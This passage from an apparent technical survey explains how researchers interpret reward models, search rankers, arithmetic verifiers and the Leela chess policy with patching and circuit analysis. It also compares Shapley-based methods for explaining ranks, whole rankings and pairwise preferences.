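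The evidence for this is much weaker than 695 pairs would suggest, because Nadaf patched only the first pair in each category, so each mean correlation averages only three pairs. The strongest correlation has a p-value of 0.0002, but that applies to the 64 components within one pair, not to other pairs. The correlation for correctness in ArmoRM rises from 0.125 to 0.42 if it is calculated from the sizes themselves instead of their ranks. For ArmoRM, the library uses the average of the 19 heads as *w*, whereas the real score weights the heads differently for each prompt.

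The patching procedure, which copies activations position by position up to the length of the shorter reply, raises further doubts. The output of the first MLP depends largely on the word at each position, so replacing it is close to replacing the text, and a large effect shows little more than that the score depends on the words. Even swapping one whole reply for the other should change the score only by the lead in score, which averaged 6.4 points for helpfulness in Skywork. A change of 30 points suggests that mixing the two replies put the network into a state that neither reply would produce alone.

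Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layer can compensate for a change in its output. Replacing that output at the last token should change the score by roughly the MLP's share of the lead, apart from the rescaling step. However, if the better reply is longer, the procedure stops copying before it reaches the last token, the only one the head uses. Patching the last MLP then has exactly zero effect, however much that MLP contributes.

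In another test, Nadaf added directions for concepts such as agreement, confidence and hedging to the residual stream. Skywork's score rose linearly with the amount added, and for all six concepts the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's cosine with *w*. A linear head would produce this pattern arithmetically if the directions reached it unchanged, so the test adds little causal evidence to the attribution. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both raised the score, so the directions probably don't isolate the concepts they are named after.

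### A search scorer that resembles a known formula

Circuit methods have worked better on a scorer for search results. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a 12-layer network that takes in a query and a document together and outputs a relevance score. BM25 is a much older formula for the same job. In its usual form, the score is

Σ_q IDF(q) · f_q(k + 1) / [f_q + k(1 − b + bL)]

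where f_q is the number of times the query word q occurs in the document, L is the document's length relative to the average, and IDF(q) is larger for rarer words. The constants k and b control the effects of repetition and length. If k = 0.5 and the document has average length, one occurrence of a word counts as 1, two count as 1.2 and five count as 1.36. Repeating a word therefore helps less and less.

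Lu and colleagues took 10,000 queries and documents and made small changes to each document. For a query about Quebec, one version might contain "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and the next might add "Quebec" at the end. Another set added a related word, such as "Toronto", to test whether the network also raises the score for similar meanings. Other sets repeated a query word several times or added irrelevant sentences.

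They then used *path patching*, which replaces the activation of one component but lets only a chosen later component respond to the change. They worked backwards from the score to find the components that feed it, then the components that feed those.

| Part of the network | Apparent role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 "matching" heads in layers 0 to 8 | Match query words to identical or similar words in the document | Replacing their outputs with averages lowered the mean score from 5.1 to −4.4 for documents with an added query word |
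| 2 heads in layers 8 and 9 | Spread information about the rarer query words to the others | Their attention to a query word correlates with its rarity (0.78 and 0.83) |
| 4 "scoring" heads in layer 10 | Collect the matches for the final score | Patching each one raised the score by more than 30% |
| One direction in the word embeddings | Stores how common each word is | It has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF, and editing it changes the score |

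The edits to the embeddings are a good test because the formula predicts whether each one should raise or lower the score. For the query "computer science department number", the researchers compared a document that repeated "computer" with one that repeated "science". The first document's score rose when they edited the embedding to make "computer" appear rarer and fell when they made it appear more common, though the pattern reversed slightly for some of the larger edits.

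The researchers also tested whether these parts together account for the score. They fitted a linear formula to the network's scores, using only the stored word rarity, the attention totals from the matching heads and the products of the two. On 12 search datasets, with a separate fit for each query length, the median correlation with the network's score was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25 itself and zero for random features.

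The formula reproduces the documents' scores better than their order. Its rank correlation with the network had a median of 0.76 and a mean of 0.66. Lu and colleagues report that it achieved 88% of the network's ranking quality on a standard measure. But random features achieved 69%, because each query had only ten documents to rank. Plain BM25 did slightly better than the network. The evidence is strong that the network matches words in roughly this way, but weaker that this matching determines which of ten plausible documents comes first. The researchers also left the MLPs for future work and note that other search formulas use similar ingredients.

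This study avoided the main problem with the patches in reward-lens. Its two documents shared the query and nearly all their words, so each patch isolated one small change. The researchers also used a formula to choose which changes to try, but no comparable formula exists for the quality of a chatbot's reply.

### Computing a sum and checking it

A language model can answer a question in one prompt and judge an answer in another, so researchers can compare the two jobs inside the same network. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Validation Gap* with four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They gave the models short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", followed by a statement about the solution that the model had to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The model acts as a verifier but gives its verdict by choosing a word, so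 they could use the difference between the logits for the two verdicts as a score for the solution.

Bertolazzi and colleagues compared solutions with and without an error and used a fast approximation to patching to find the connections that mattered. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the verdicts almost perfectly. Many of these connections involved attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits in the equation with the digits in the final answer. Their attention is high if the digits match and low if they don't. The researchers call them *consistency heads*.

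These heads compare two numbers in the solution without checking the sum, so a solution with the same wrong number in both places should pass, and it usually did. For solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the general-purpose Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters classified only 12.4% of the pairs correctly. Yet all four models always gave the right result when they completed the equation themselves.

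To confirm the heads' role, the researchers ran the model on a solution with the same error in both places and replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from a solution where only the equation was wrong. This was enough to control the model's verdict. A correct explanation of how the model adds would not have revealed this weakness, because the model doesn't use its own sum when it judges someone else's.

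The check seems to fail because the middle layers compare the digits before the model has computed the sum. The circuit for computing the sum lies mostly in the higher layers, and a probe could read the correct result only there. Adding the residual stream from layer 22, where the sum is available, to layer 1 raised accuracy on the consistent errors by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the errors the model could already detect. This is strong evidence for that explanation.

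The comparison has unusually few confounds because the scorer and the decision-maker have the same weights and the researchers used logits in both cases. But it covers only small models and additions of two single-digit numbers, and larger models may check their work differently. A reward model trained on comparisons might also develop a better check than a language model that is only prompted for a verdict.

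### Look-ahead in a chess policy

The best-studied circuit in a policy outside language is in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that combines a value head, a policy head and a search, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and tested whether the policy still takes future moves into account. The 15-layer network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so the researchers could patch one square at a time.

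They measured the change in the log odds of the best move. If that move, *a*, has probability p and logit z_a, softmax gives

log[p/(1 − p)] = z_a − log Σ_{k≠a} e^(z_k)

The last term is a smooth version of the highest logit among the other moves. As with an ordinary logit difference, any amount added equally to every logit cancels. But this measure compares the move with all its alternatives, while the measure for "Paris" and "Rome" uses only one alternative.

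The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles with a single best line of play that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. Patching between the two boards should then reveal what Leela computes that the weaker network doesn't.

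If Leela looks ahead, activations on h4, the destination of the third move, should affect its decision to play the knight to g6, even though neither side's next move is to h4. Patching activations on the third move's destination square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the best first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The most important other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, had an average effect of only 0.55.

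One attention head appeared to carry this information from the third-move square to the first-move square. Setting a single attention weight in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds of the best move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe could also read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

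The three results support one another, since the probe finds the future move and the two interventions show that the network uses information stored on that move's square. However, the puzzles were harder than ordinary positions, many involved a sacrifice, and Leela had solved them all. Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, and the effects were weaker when it landed elsewhere.

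Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this variation by sorting the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The attention head mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere, and much less in other patterns. It was also more important in lines that led to checkmate, while a different head was more active in lines that didn't. The network also contained some information about the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe for the seventh was only slightly better than one for an untrained network.

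Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two lines of play a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. We would expect this if the policy compares the two lines, but Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern-matching might produce the same results.

### When the policy overrides a correct solution

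Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela got wrong, so their results couldn't show whether look-ahead determines the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network's failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They passed the activations from each layer to the policy head while switching off the contributions of all later layers, which gave a choice of move at every depth. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the output.

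Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead tests. As before, the third-move square was unusually important, and cutting the same attention weight lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probe was up to 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The look-ahead circuit was therefore still working in positions where Leela played the wrong move.

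Leela usually replaced the correct moves with safer ones. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from Stockfish to measure how each layer's preferred moves would affect king safety and threats. Later layers gave more weight to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

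They then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the policy gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more than before but failed on 129 that it had solved. The experiment is good evidence that excessive caution contributes to the failures. It doesn't isolate the override completely, because the change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

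Leela's policy apparently fails on the forgotten puzzles because it applies a pattern that works well in ordinary games to rare positions where it is wrong. The training objective doesn't seem to cause the error. The policy learns to match the moves that a search visits most often, and on these puzzles an average of 93% of the search's visits went to the correct move.

Someone relying only on a correct description of the look-ahead circuit would predict the wrong move in all 8,648 positions. The patching measure does not reveal this. In one forgotten puzzle with a checkmate in two moves, cutting the attention weight lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a change in log odds of 1.79, which would count as a large effect in a solved puzzle. But Leela's first choice was a different move before and after the cut. Log odds remove shifts that all moves share, but they are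 still a continuous quantity, and explaining them is not the same as explaining which move Leela chooses.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head assigned a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move Leela's policy chose. An explanation of the value head's ranking would therefore give the wrong reason for the policy's choice, even though the two heads share a body. The value head has some advantage in this comparison because it evaluates the board after the move, which leaves it one less move to work out. The full engine also recovers the forgotten solutions if it has enough time to search.

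### Errors that don't depend on the kind of network

The disagreement that Nadaf found isn't evidence of something special about scorers, because similar errors occur in policies. *Attribution patching* is a fast substitute for activation patching that uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. If M is the measured output and δ is the change in the activation, the estimate is ∇M·δ. Suppose M = a² and we change *a* from 1 to 2. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2, but the true effect is 3. The estimate omits half the second derivative times δ², which is 1 here.

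*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with real patching in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. In GPT-2, one attention head known to help detect repeated names ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate. The main cause of these errors was the curvature of the rest of the network, which was almost unrelated to the curvature at the component itself.

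Zhang and Wang reduced the error by adding the curvature term. When GPT-2 had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, one correction lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. In another model, one correction raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change in the activation was too large, but five steps lowered it to 18%.

Even without the correction, the rank correlation between the estimates and real patching ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The contrast with Nadaf's negative correlations doesn't show that scorers are harder to explain, because the methods differ. A gradient includes a component's effects through all later layers, whereas the shares in reward-lens count only its direct contribution to the score. Zhang and Wang also used a different rank correlation and prompts with matching positions. A fair test would apply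 one method to a reward model and a chatbot built from the same language model, with replies that differ by only a word or two.

The way researchers test a circuit can also make it look better or worse than it is. They usually keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and measure how closely the output matches the original. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit whose output probabilities were closer to the full model's gave the same answers as the full model less often on new prompts than the other circuit did.

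Across the four methods, using a logit difference still ranked the worse circuit higher in 16.4% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for the closeness score. Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals were changing how the remaining components worked. They selected 100 pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals without altering either circuit. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

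When signals were taken from other prompts, which is the usual method, the worse circuit gave the right answer only about 1 to 2 percentage points less often on average, so many of these mistakes would have little practical effect. Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of target. A small shift in probability can change the answer if two options are nearly tied, while a much larger shift may leave it the same.

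The same issue arises for a scorer, but a single score doesn't include an answer to compare, so the researcher has to decide whether a circuit should reproduce the scores or the ranking they produce. The formula that Lu and colleagues fitted for the search network matched the scores better than the ranking, although the ranking is what a person searching sees.

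## Methods that explain rankings and preferences

A person using a search engine sees an ordered list, not the scores behind it. The Shapley formula can explain any number that changes as features become known, including a result's place in the list. For a scorer trained on comparisons, ranks share an advantage with score differences: the prompt offset doesn't affect them. With ranks, we can also ask questions about the whole field, such as why an applicant came fifth out of twenty.

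### Explaining one item's rank

*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) can explain a ranked item's score, its rank, whether it is in the top *k* (1 if it is, 0 if not), or why it ranks above or below another particular item. To hide a feature, the method replaces the item's value for that feature with values from other items, recomputes the score, and puts the altered item back among the unaltered ones.

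The weights in a scoring formula can be a poor guide to the ranking, even if everyone knows the formula. For example, a college might score applicants by 0.8 × grade + 0.2 × essay.

| Applicant | Grade | Essay | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9.0 | 9 | 9.00 | 1 |
| Ben | 9.1 | 6 | 8.48 | 2 |
| Cleo | 9.2 | 3 | 7.96 | 3 |

The grade has four times the weight of the essay, but the applicants' grades barely differ, and the final ranking is the reverse of the ranking by grade. To explain Ana's rank, we replace her hidden values with Ben's and then with Cleo's, and average the two resulting ranks. If two applicants tie, each gets the average of the two places.

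| What we keep of Ana's | Rank with Ben's values | Rank with Cleo's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Grade | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Essay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The essay's Shapley value is ½[(2 − 1) + (2.5 − 1)] = 1.25 places gained, and the grade's is ½[(2 − 2.5) + (1 − 1)] = −0.25. They add up to 1, which is Ana's rise from an average rank of 2 to first place.

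This example is an argument against reading the weights, but it doesn't yet support explaining ranks, because Shapley values for Ana's score also put the essay first, with 0.2 × (9 − 4.5) = 0.9 for the essay and 0.8 × (9.0 − 9.15) = −0.12 for the grade. Explanations of scores and ranks differ when a change in an item's score doesn't move it past a rival. In an example from Pliatsika and colleagues, Dia is third of eight applicants. A better essay would raise her score from 4.4 to 4.6, but she would still be third.

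The difference also appears in real data. CSRankings orders 189 American computer science departments by their publications in four areas. Texas A&M is 34th. Interdisciplinary work contributes most to its score, and theory contributes negatively. When rank is explained instead, all four areas help: systems research gains it 20.8 places, AI 19.5, interdisciplinary work 18.7 and theory 2.0. An area can contribute negatively to score but positively to rank because a few very high scores pull up the average, leaving over 70% of departments below it, whereas ranks don't depend on how far ahead the leaders are. Pliatsika and colleagues advise Texas A&M to prioritise systems research to improve its rank. But the contributions of the top three areas differ by only about two places, and Shapley values don't measure how a few more papers would change the rank.

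The method explains a pair by filling in one item's hidden features with the other's values. Georgia Tech ranks fifth and Stanford sixth, although Stanford has higher values in AI, theory and interdisciplinary work. Georgia Tech's lead in systems research, 7.8 against 5.4, contributes about five places and outweighs the rest. The University of Michigan has an even higher systems value, 9.0, but still ranks below Stanford.

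The method also works on learned rankers, which have no simple weights to read. One dataset described applicants to a moving company by sex, race and weightlifting ability. Sex had little importance in one ranker, but race raised some applicants by roughly 400 places out of 2,000. Race remained important after the researchers trained the ranker on data adjusted for fairness.

### How well rank explanations did

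Pliatsika and colleagues tested whether items with similar features and ranks get similar explanations. On CSRankings, only the two methods that targeted rank gave such items similar explanations consistently. SHAP, applied to the score, gave nearly identical explanations to departments with similar features even when their ranks were far apart.

They also checked whether each explanation adds up to the outcome it explains. Their method averaged 1.00, where 1 is perfect, but this is weak evidence of quality because exact Shapley values always add up, whatever the target. The test mainly measures how accurate the approximation is.

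In a user study, seven people answered questions about CSRankings using rank explanations and six using score explanations. The rank group got 73% right and the score group 67%, a difference of just over one question out of 22. The researchers describe this as preliminary evidence. Some people in the score group struggled with departments whose scores were almost equal, because they couldn't tell how many places a small gap in score corresponded to.

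### Explaining a whole list

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) explains the order of an entire list. The method hides a feature by giving every item the same substitute value, so the feature can no longer distinguish the items. It compares the new order with the original using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which is 1 if nothing has moved and −1 if the list is reversed. A feature gets a large Shapley value if revealing it helps restore the original order.

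Heuss and colleagues say that an explanation of a ranking should capture combinations of features, give higher values to more important features, and take account of the other items in the list. Applying SHAP to each item's score doesn't take account of the other items. In a simulated hiring system, the model adds up an applicant's skills, experience and grades, then usually multiplies the total by 0.1 if the applicant doesn't meet the minimum requirements. If everyone on the list meets them, the requirements can't affect the order. RankingSHAP then gives them a value close to zero, but score-level SHAP still treats them as important, because failing them would have sharply lowered any applicant's score.

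In another list, the applicant with the best skills, experience and grades came from a university that the model is biased against. It multiplies the scores of that university's graduates by 0.7. RankingSHAP, unlike score-level SHAP, gave the university a higher value for this list than for an ordinary one, which is a sign of the bias.

The researchers then tested the methods on two collections of search queries. The table shows how far, on average, each method placed the three most important features from their correct positions in the order of importance. RankLIME alters the inputs and fits a simple linear model to the resulting rankings.

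| Method | Data with 46 features | Data with 136 features |
|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| RankLIME | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| SHAP on the scores of the top five documents | 2.7 | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.1 | 66.9 |

RankingSHAP was almost certain to win because the positions treated as correct came from a much longer calculation of the same quantity it estimates. The score-level method's poor performance is the useful result. With 136 features, someone who used explanations of scores to find out what determined the order would usually have picked the wrong features.

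### Which measure of a list

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, explain how good a list is instead of how closely it matches the original order. Their main measure is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a standard score for search results. In its simplest form it starts from

DCG = Σ_j rel_j / log₂(j + 1)

where rel_j is the relevance of the document in position *j*, and divides this by the highest value any order could achieve. Two documents with relevances of 3 and 1 give 3 + 1/1.585 = 3.63 in the right order and 1 + 3/1.585 = 2.89 in the wrong order, so swapping them lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.80. If the relevances are 3 and 2.9, the swap lowers it only to 0.99. Kendall's tau falls from 1 to −1 in both cases. RankSHAP therefore gives little credit to a feature that only separates near-equals, while RankingSHAP counts every swapped pair the same.

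NDCG needs a relevance value for each document. People can supply these values, but Chowdhury and colleagues mostly infer them from the ranker's own scores. If the scorer was trained on comparisons, the arbitrary zero is then a problem again, because it affects NDCG. Adding 100 to both scores in the first example leaves the order unchanged, but swapping the documents now lowers NDCG only to 0.996.

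Chowdhury and colleagues adapt four Shapley axioms to rankings. Three match conditions that Beechey and colleagues used for agents. The fourth requires that a feature's share not fall if its contribution to every set of other features rises, and it replaces the condition that shares combine linearly. Chowdhury and colleagues also require that the quality measure not fall when a document becomes more relevant or a more relevant document moves up. They conclude that RankSHAP satisfies all four axioms and RankingSHAP satisfies none.

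Heuss and colleagues are right that RankingSHAP, as they define it, inherits the Shapley axioms. Kendall's tau against the original order is a single number for each set of known features, and the Shapley value of any such number satisfies the axioms. On the other side of the dispute, Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a different formula, which uses tau to compare the ranker with a simplified model of it. The axioms can't settle which quantity to explain, because they hold for Kendall's tau, NDCG, a rank or a raw score.

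To test the methods, Chowdhury and colleagues used the seven words with the largest attributions to rebuild each ranking. They scored each document by adding up the attributions of the words it contained, then compared the resulting order with the original using Kendall's tau. For a ranker built on the language model BERT, RankSHAP reached 0.59 on lists of ten documents, RankingSHAP 0.45 and RankLIME 0.41. A tau of 0.59 means about 80% of document pairs were in their original order. On lists of 100 documents, RankSHAP fell to 0.39. Across all the rankers and datasets, it beat the best competing method by about 26% on average, but the comparison didn't include SHAP applied to the documents' scores.

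Thirty people also used the explanations to put five passages in order and guess the search query. Those who saw RankSHAP's attributions reached a tau of 0.56, compared with 0.52 for RankingSHAP and 0.23 for random attributions. RankSHAP's lead over RankingSHAP is therefore 8%. The paper reports a 19% lead over the strongest competing method, but that is the lead over RankLIME, which came third. People also guessed the query better with RankSHAP, with an average similarity to the real one of 0.69 against 0.58.

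### Preferences that no score can represent

All these methods assume that the items have an order. Pairwise preferences sometimes don't, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No score *r* can reproduce such a cycle, because

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

so the three differences can't all be positive. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, therefore explain a function g(a, b) that takes both items and outputs how strongly it favours the first. Its only constraint is that g(b, a) = −g(a, b). An ordinary reward model is the special case g(a, b) = r(a) − r(b).

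SHAP can be run on *g* by joining the two items into one long input, but every feature then gets two values, one for each item. Suppose g(a, b) = 2 × (speed of a − speed of b), the speeds are 7 and 6, and the average speed is 4. SHAP gives a's speed +6 and b's speed −4. If the average were 6.5, each would get +1, even though the two items are the same. For d features, the number of feature sets also grows from 2^d to 2^(2d), so seven features require 16,384 sets instead of 128.

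Their method, Pref-SHAP, reveals or hides a feature in both items together:

v(C) = average of g(a′, b′)

where a′ and b′ keep the real values of the features in C, and the average runs over likely values for the rest. With speed hidden, the average of *g* is zero. With speed known, it is 2 × (7 − 6) = 2, so speed gets a single value of +2. If we swap the items, the value becomes −2. A similar function hides facts about the setting of a contest, such as the surface of a tennis court, while keeping both players fixed. The prompt has the same role when a reward model compares two replies.

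Hu and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 artificial items in three groups, with 40,000 contests between them. The feature that decided a contest depended on which groups the two items came from, so no overall ranking fitted the results. A model of *g* predicted new contests with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for a single-score model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In contests between the first two groups, Pref-SHAP identified the deciding feature, but SHAP on the single score did not.

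Much of this advantage comes from the model rather than the explanation. SHAP may have described the single-score model correctly, but that model was wrong about the contests. If g(a, b) = r(a) − r(b), as in a standard reward model, and the method fills in each item's hidden features separately, Pref-SHAP gives exactly the difference between the two items' SHAP values, so it adds no information. It becomes useful if people's preferences contain cycles and developers train a model that can represent them.

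The results on real contests are less clear. For 60,000 Pokémon battles, the general model had an AUC of 0.86 and the single-score model 0.82. Both speed and type mattered in the Pref-SHAP explanation, while SHAP on the single score picked up only type. For 106 fights between male chameleons, the AUCs were 0.92 and 0.80. Having larger jaws than the opponent appeared to be a disadvantage in the Pref-SHAP explanation, which an earlier analysis hadn't found. For professional tennis, the AUCs were only 0.58 and 0.52. Hu and colleagues use the tennis model to explain Novak Djokovic's losses and suggest that he is weaker against shorter players, but the explanation is weak evidence about tennis because the model predicts so poorly.

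### Contrasts for reward models

Another way to explain a preference is to find out what would reverse it, as researchers have done for credit decisions. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies this to pairs of chatbot replies. The method rewrites replies along broad qualities that people use to judge them, then compares their scores again. A rewrite that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a *semifactual*. Suppose the egg-boiling reply that gives times scores higher than the other reply. If it still scores higher when made less polite, but not when made vaguer, precision probably matters more than politeness in this comparison.

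The paper reports strong results against two baseline methods, and uses collections of these rewrites to find patterns in a model's preferences. But the method is not guaranteed to find a counterfactual for a given pair. The researchers also want the rewriting to depend more closely on the reward model, so that the method looks for changes that model is sensitive to.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) compares two courses of action from the same starting point, for agents that act over many steps. In the paper's example, a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, so a user might guess that the reward function penalises swerving. The alternative could actually happen because it starts from a real situation and uses only possible actions.

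Their method searches for alternatives that do well on six criteria:

- The rewards of the two courses differ greatly.
- The actions and positions are otherwise similar.
- The example differs from those the user has already seen.
- It starts where the choice of action matters a lot to the agent.
- An agent trained on the reward would plausibly behave this way.
- Both courses are short.

The researchers tested the explanations on a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. The reward function came from 1,000 expert demonstrations. They trained a small neural network, rather than people, on 800 explanations and measured how well it predicted the rewards of new examples. The network predicted best with explanations from their main search method and much worse with randomly chosen ones. Even so, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most about 0.60.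 Of the six criteria, a large difference in reward helped most, while shortness had little effect. People may benefit more from short examples, though, because a network can use all 46 features of a course of action at once. The study covers one reward function and one environment.

Starting both courses in the same state removes only part of the effect of potential shaping. With no discounting, shaping adds Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) to a course's total reward, so it can still affect the comparison if the courses end in different states. If the potential is 6 points higher in the left lane, a three-step swerve into that lane gains an extra 2 points per step on average. A user could mistake this gain for a preference for the left lane, although shaping does not change the best policy. Comparing courses that also end in the same state would avoid the problem.

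### Rivals, jumps and computing time

An explanation of a rank also has to account for the competition. If Dan applies to the college with a grade of 4 and an essay mark of 10, his score of 5.2 puts him last, and Ana's score and rank don't change. But the explanation of her rank changes if we add Dan's values to those that replace Ana's hidden ones.

| What we keep of Ana's | Average rank without Dan | Average rank with Dan |
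|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.5 |
| Grade | 2.5 | 2 |
| Essay | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The grade's Shapley value rises from −0.25 to +0.75, and the essay's falls from 1.25 to 0.75. Both explanations are correct, because Ana's grade is an advantage over Dan but not over Ben or Cleo. Explanations of scores also change if their reference values come from the current applicants, but a researcher can keep those values fixed, whereas a rank always depends on who else is in the list. When a chatbot chooses the best of several candidate replies, the explanation of its choice may change each time it writes new candidates.

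Ranks also change in jumps. Ana's essay mark could fall from 9 to 6.5 without affecting her rank, but a further drop to 6.3 would put her behind Ben. The gradient of her rank is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't explain it directly. When many items have nearly equal scores, a small change to one item can move it many places. Pliatsika and colleagues found that some items outside the top 10% of a ranking could enter it if particular values changed.

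*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard such explanations are to compute. It studies how much each weight in a formula contributes to a ranking, assuming that each weight could have taken several other values. A weight's contribution depends on which aspect of the ranking is being explained. In one example, two columns of a table each have a weight of 1 but could have had a weight of 2. Each weight contributes 0.75 to the overall order. For the position of the fourth row, the first weight contributes +0.375 places and the second −1.125, because that row comes first only if the second column alone has a weight of 2.

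The target also affects whether an exact answer is practical. The table gives their results for scores that are weighted sums. "Feasible" means the time grows only as a power of the problem's size. "Hard" means at least as difficult as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

| Quantity explained | Small whole numbers | Numbers with many digits |
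|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs that change order | Feasible | Hard |
| One item's position | Feasible | Hard |
| Whether an item is in the top *k* | Hard | Hard |
| Largest move by any item | Hard | Hard |

An item's average position is easier to compute than its chance of being in the top *k*. The average is 1 plus the sum of each rival's chance of being ahead, and each of those chances involves only two items. Whether an item is in the top *k* depends on how many rivals are ahead at the same time. Suppose an item has two rivals, each ahead of it half the time. If they are always ahead together, the item comes first half the time and third half the time. If exactly one of them is ahead each time, the item is always second. Its average position is 2 in both cases, but its chance of coming first is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

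These results also apply when the features are whole columns, as in RankingSHAP, but they concern exact answers for any number of columns. Checking every combination is feasible when the number of columns is small and fixed, and sampling gives an approximate answer efficiently however many columns there are. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) explains how each part of a complex query changes an answer's rank, and it can use exact values because a query has few parts.

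Ranks are not always much slower to explain than scores, because exact Shapley values are hard to compute for both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing them is NP-hard in general. On a dataset of about 3,500 people with ten features each, Pliatsika and colleagues needed about 33 minutes per person to explain either the score or the rank exactly. When they used only 20 comparison people and stored results from earlier calculations, explaining a rank took 9 seconds, and the explanation almost perfectly reproduced the person's actual rank.

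With a large reward model, most of the computation goes into running the network. To explain why one of 16 replies came first, a method like ShaRP alters only that reply, so for each combination of hidden features and substitute values it rescores one reply and reuses the other 15 scores. A method like RankingSHAP alters every reply at once, so it has to rescore all 16.

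## When the size of a score matters as well as the order

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are. This doesn't matter for some uses of a score, but in others those distances help determine the result, so an explanation of the ranking alone is incomplete.

Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the order of the scores, and only to find the highest. If the scores of three candidates change from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 9, the chatbot still returns the same reply. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair of replies correctly is optimal for this purpose, because the highest-scoring candidate is always the best one the chatbot wrote. Sun and colleagues had this kind of use in mind when they argued that a reward model need only get the order right.

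When a filter uses a fixed threshold, its results depend on the actual scores as well as their order. Adding 0.2 to every verifier score preserves the order, but a filter that accepts solutions above 0.5 will then accept some that it used to reject. Policy training depends on the gaps between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so the order alone is not enough, but the actual values are not needed.

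### The same order with opposite effects

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a prompt, one poor, one middling and one good, and writes each a third of the time. Reward models L and H rank the replies in the same order, but L gives the middling reply a low score and H gives it a high one.

| Reply | Score from L | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation | Score from H | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
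|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | −0.37 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.63 | −1.41 |
| Middling | 0.1 | −0.27 | −0.59 | 0.9 | +0.27 | +0.59 |
| Good | 1 | +0.63 | +1.41 | 1 | +0.37 | +0.82 |

Training makes a reply more likely if it scores above the chatbot's average and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate logit for each reply, a small training step changes the logit of reply y by

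Δz(y) = η · π(y) · [r(y) − r̄]

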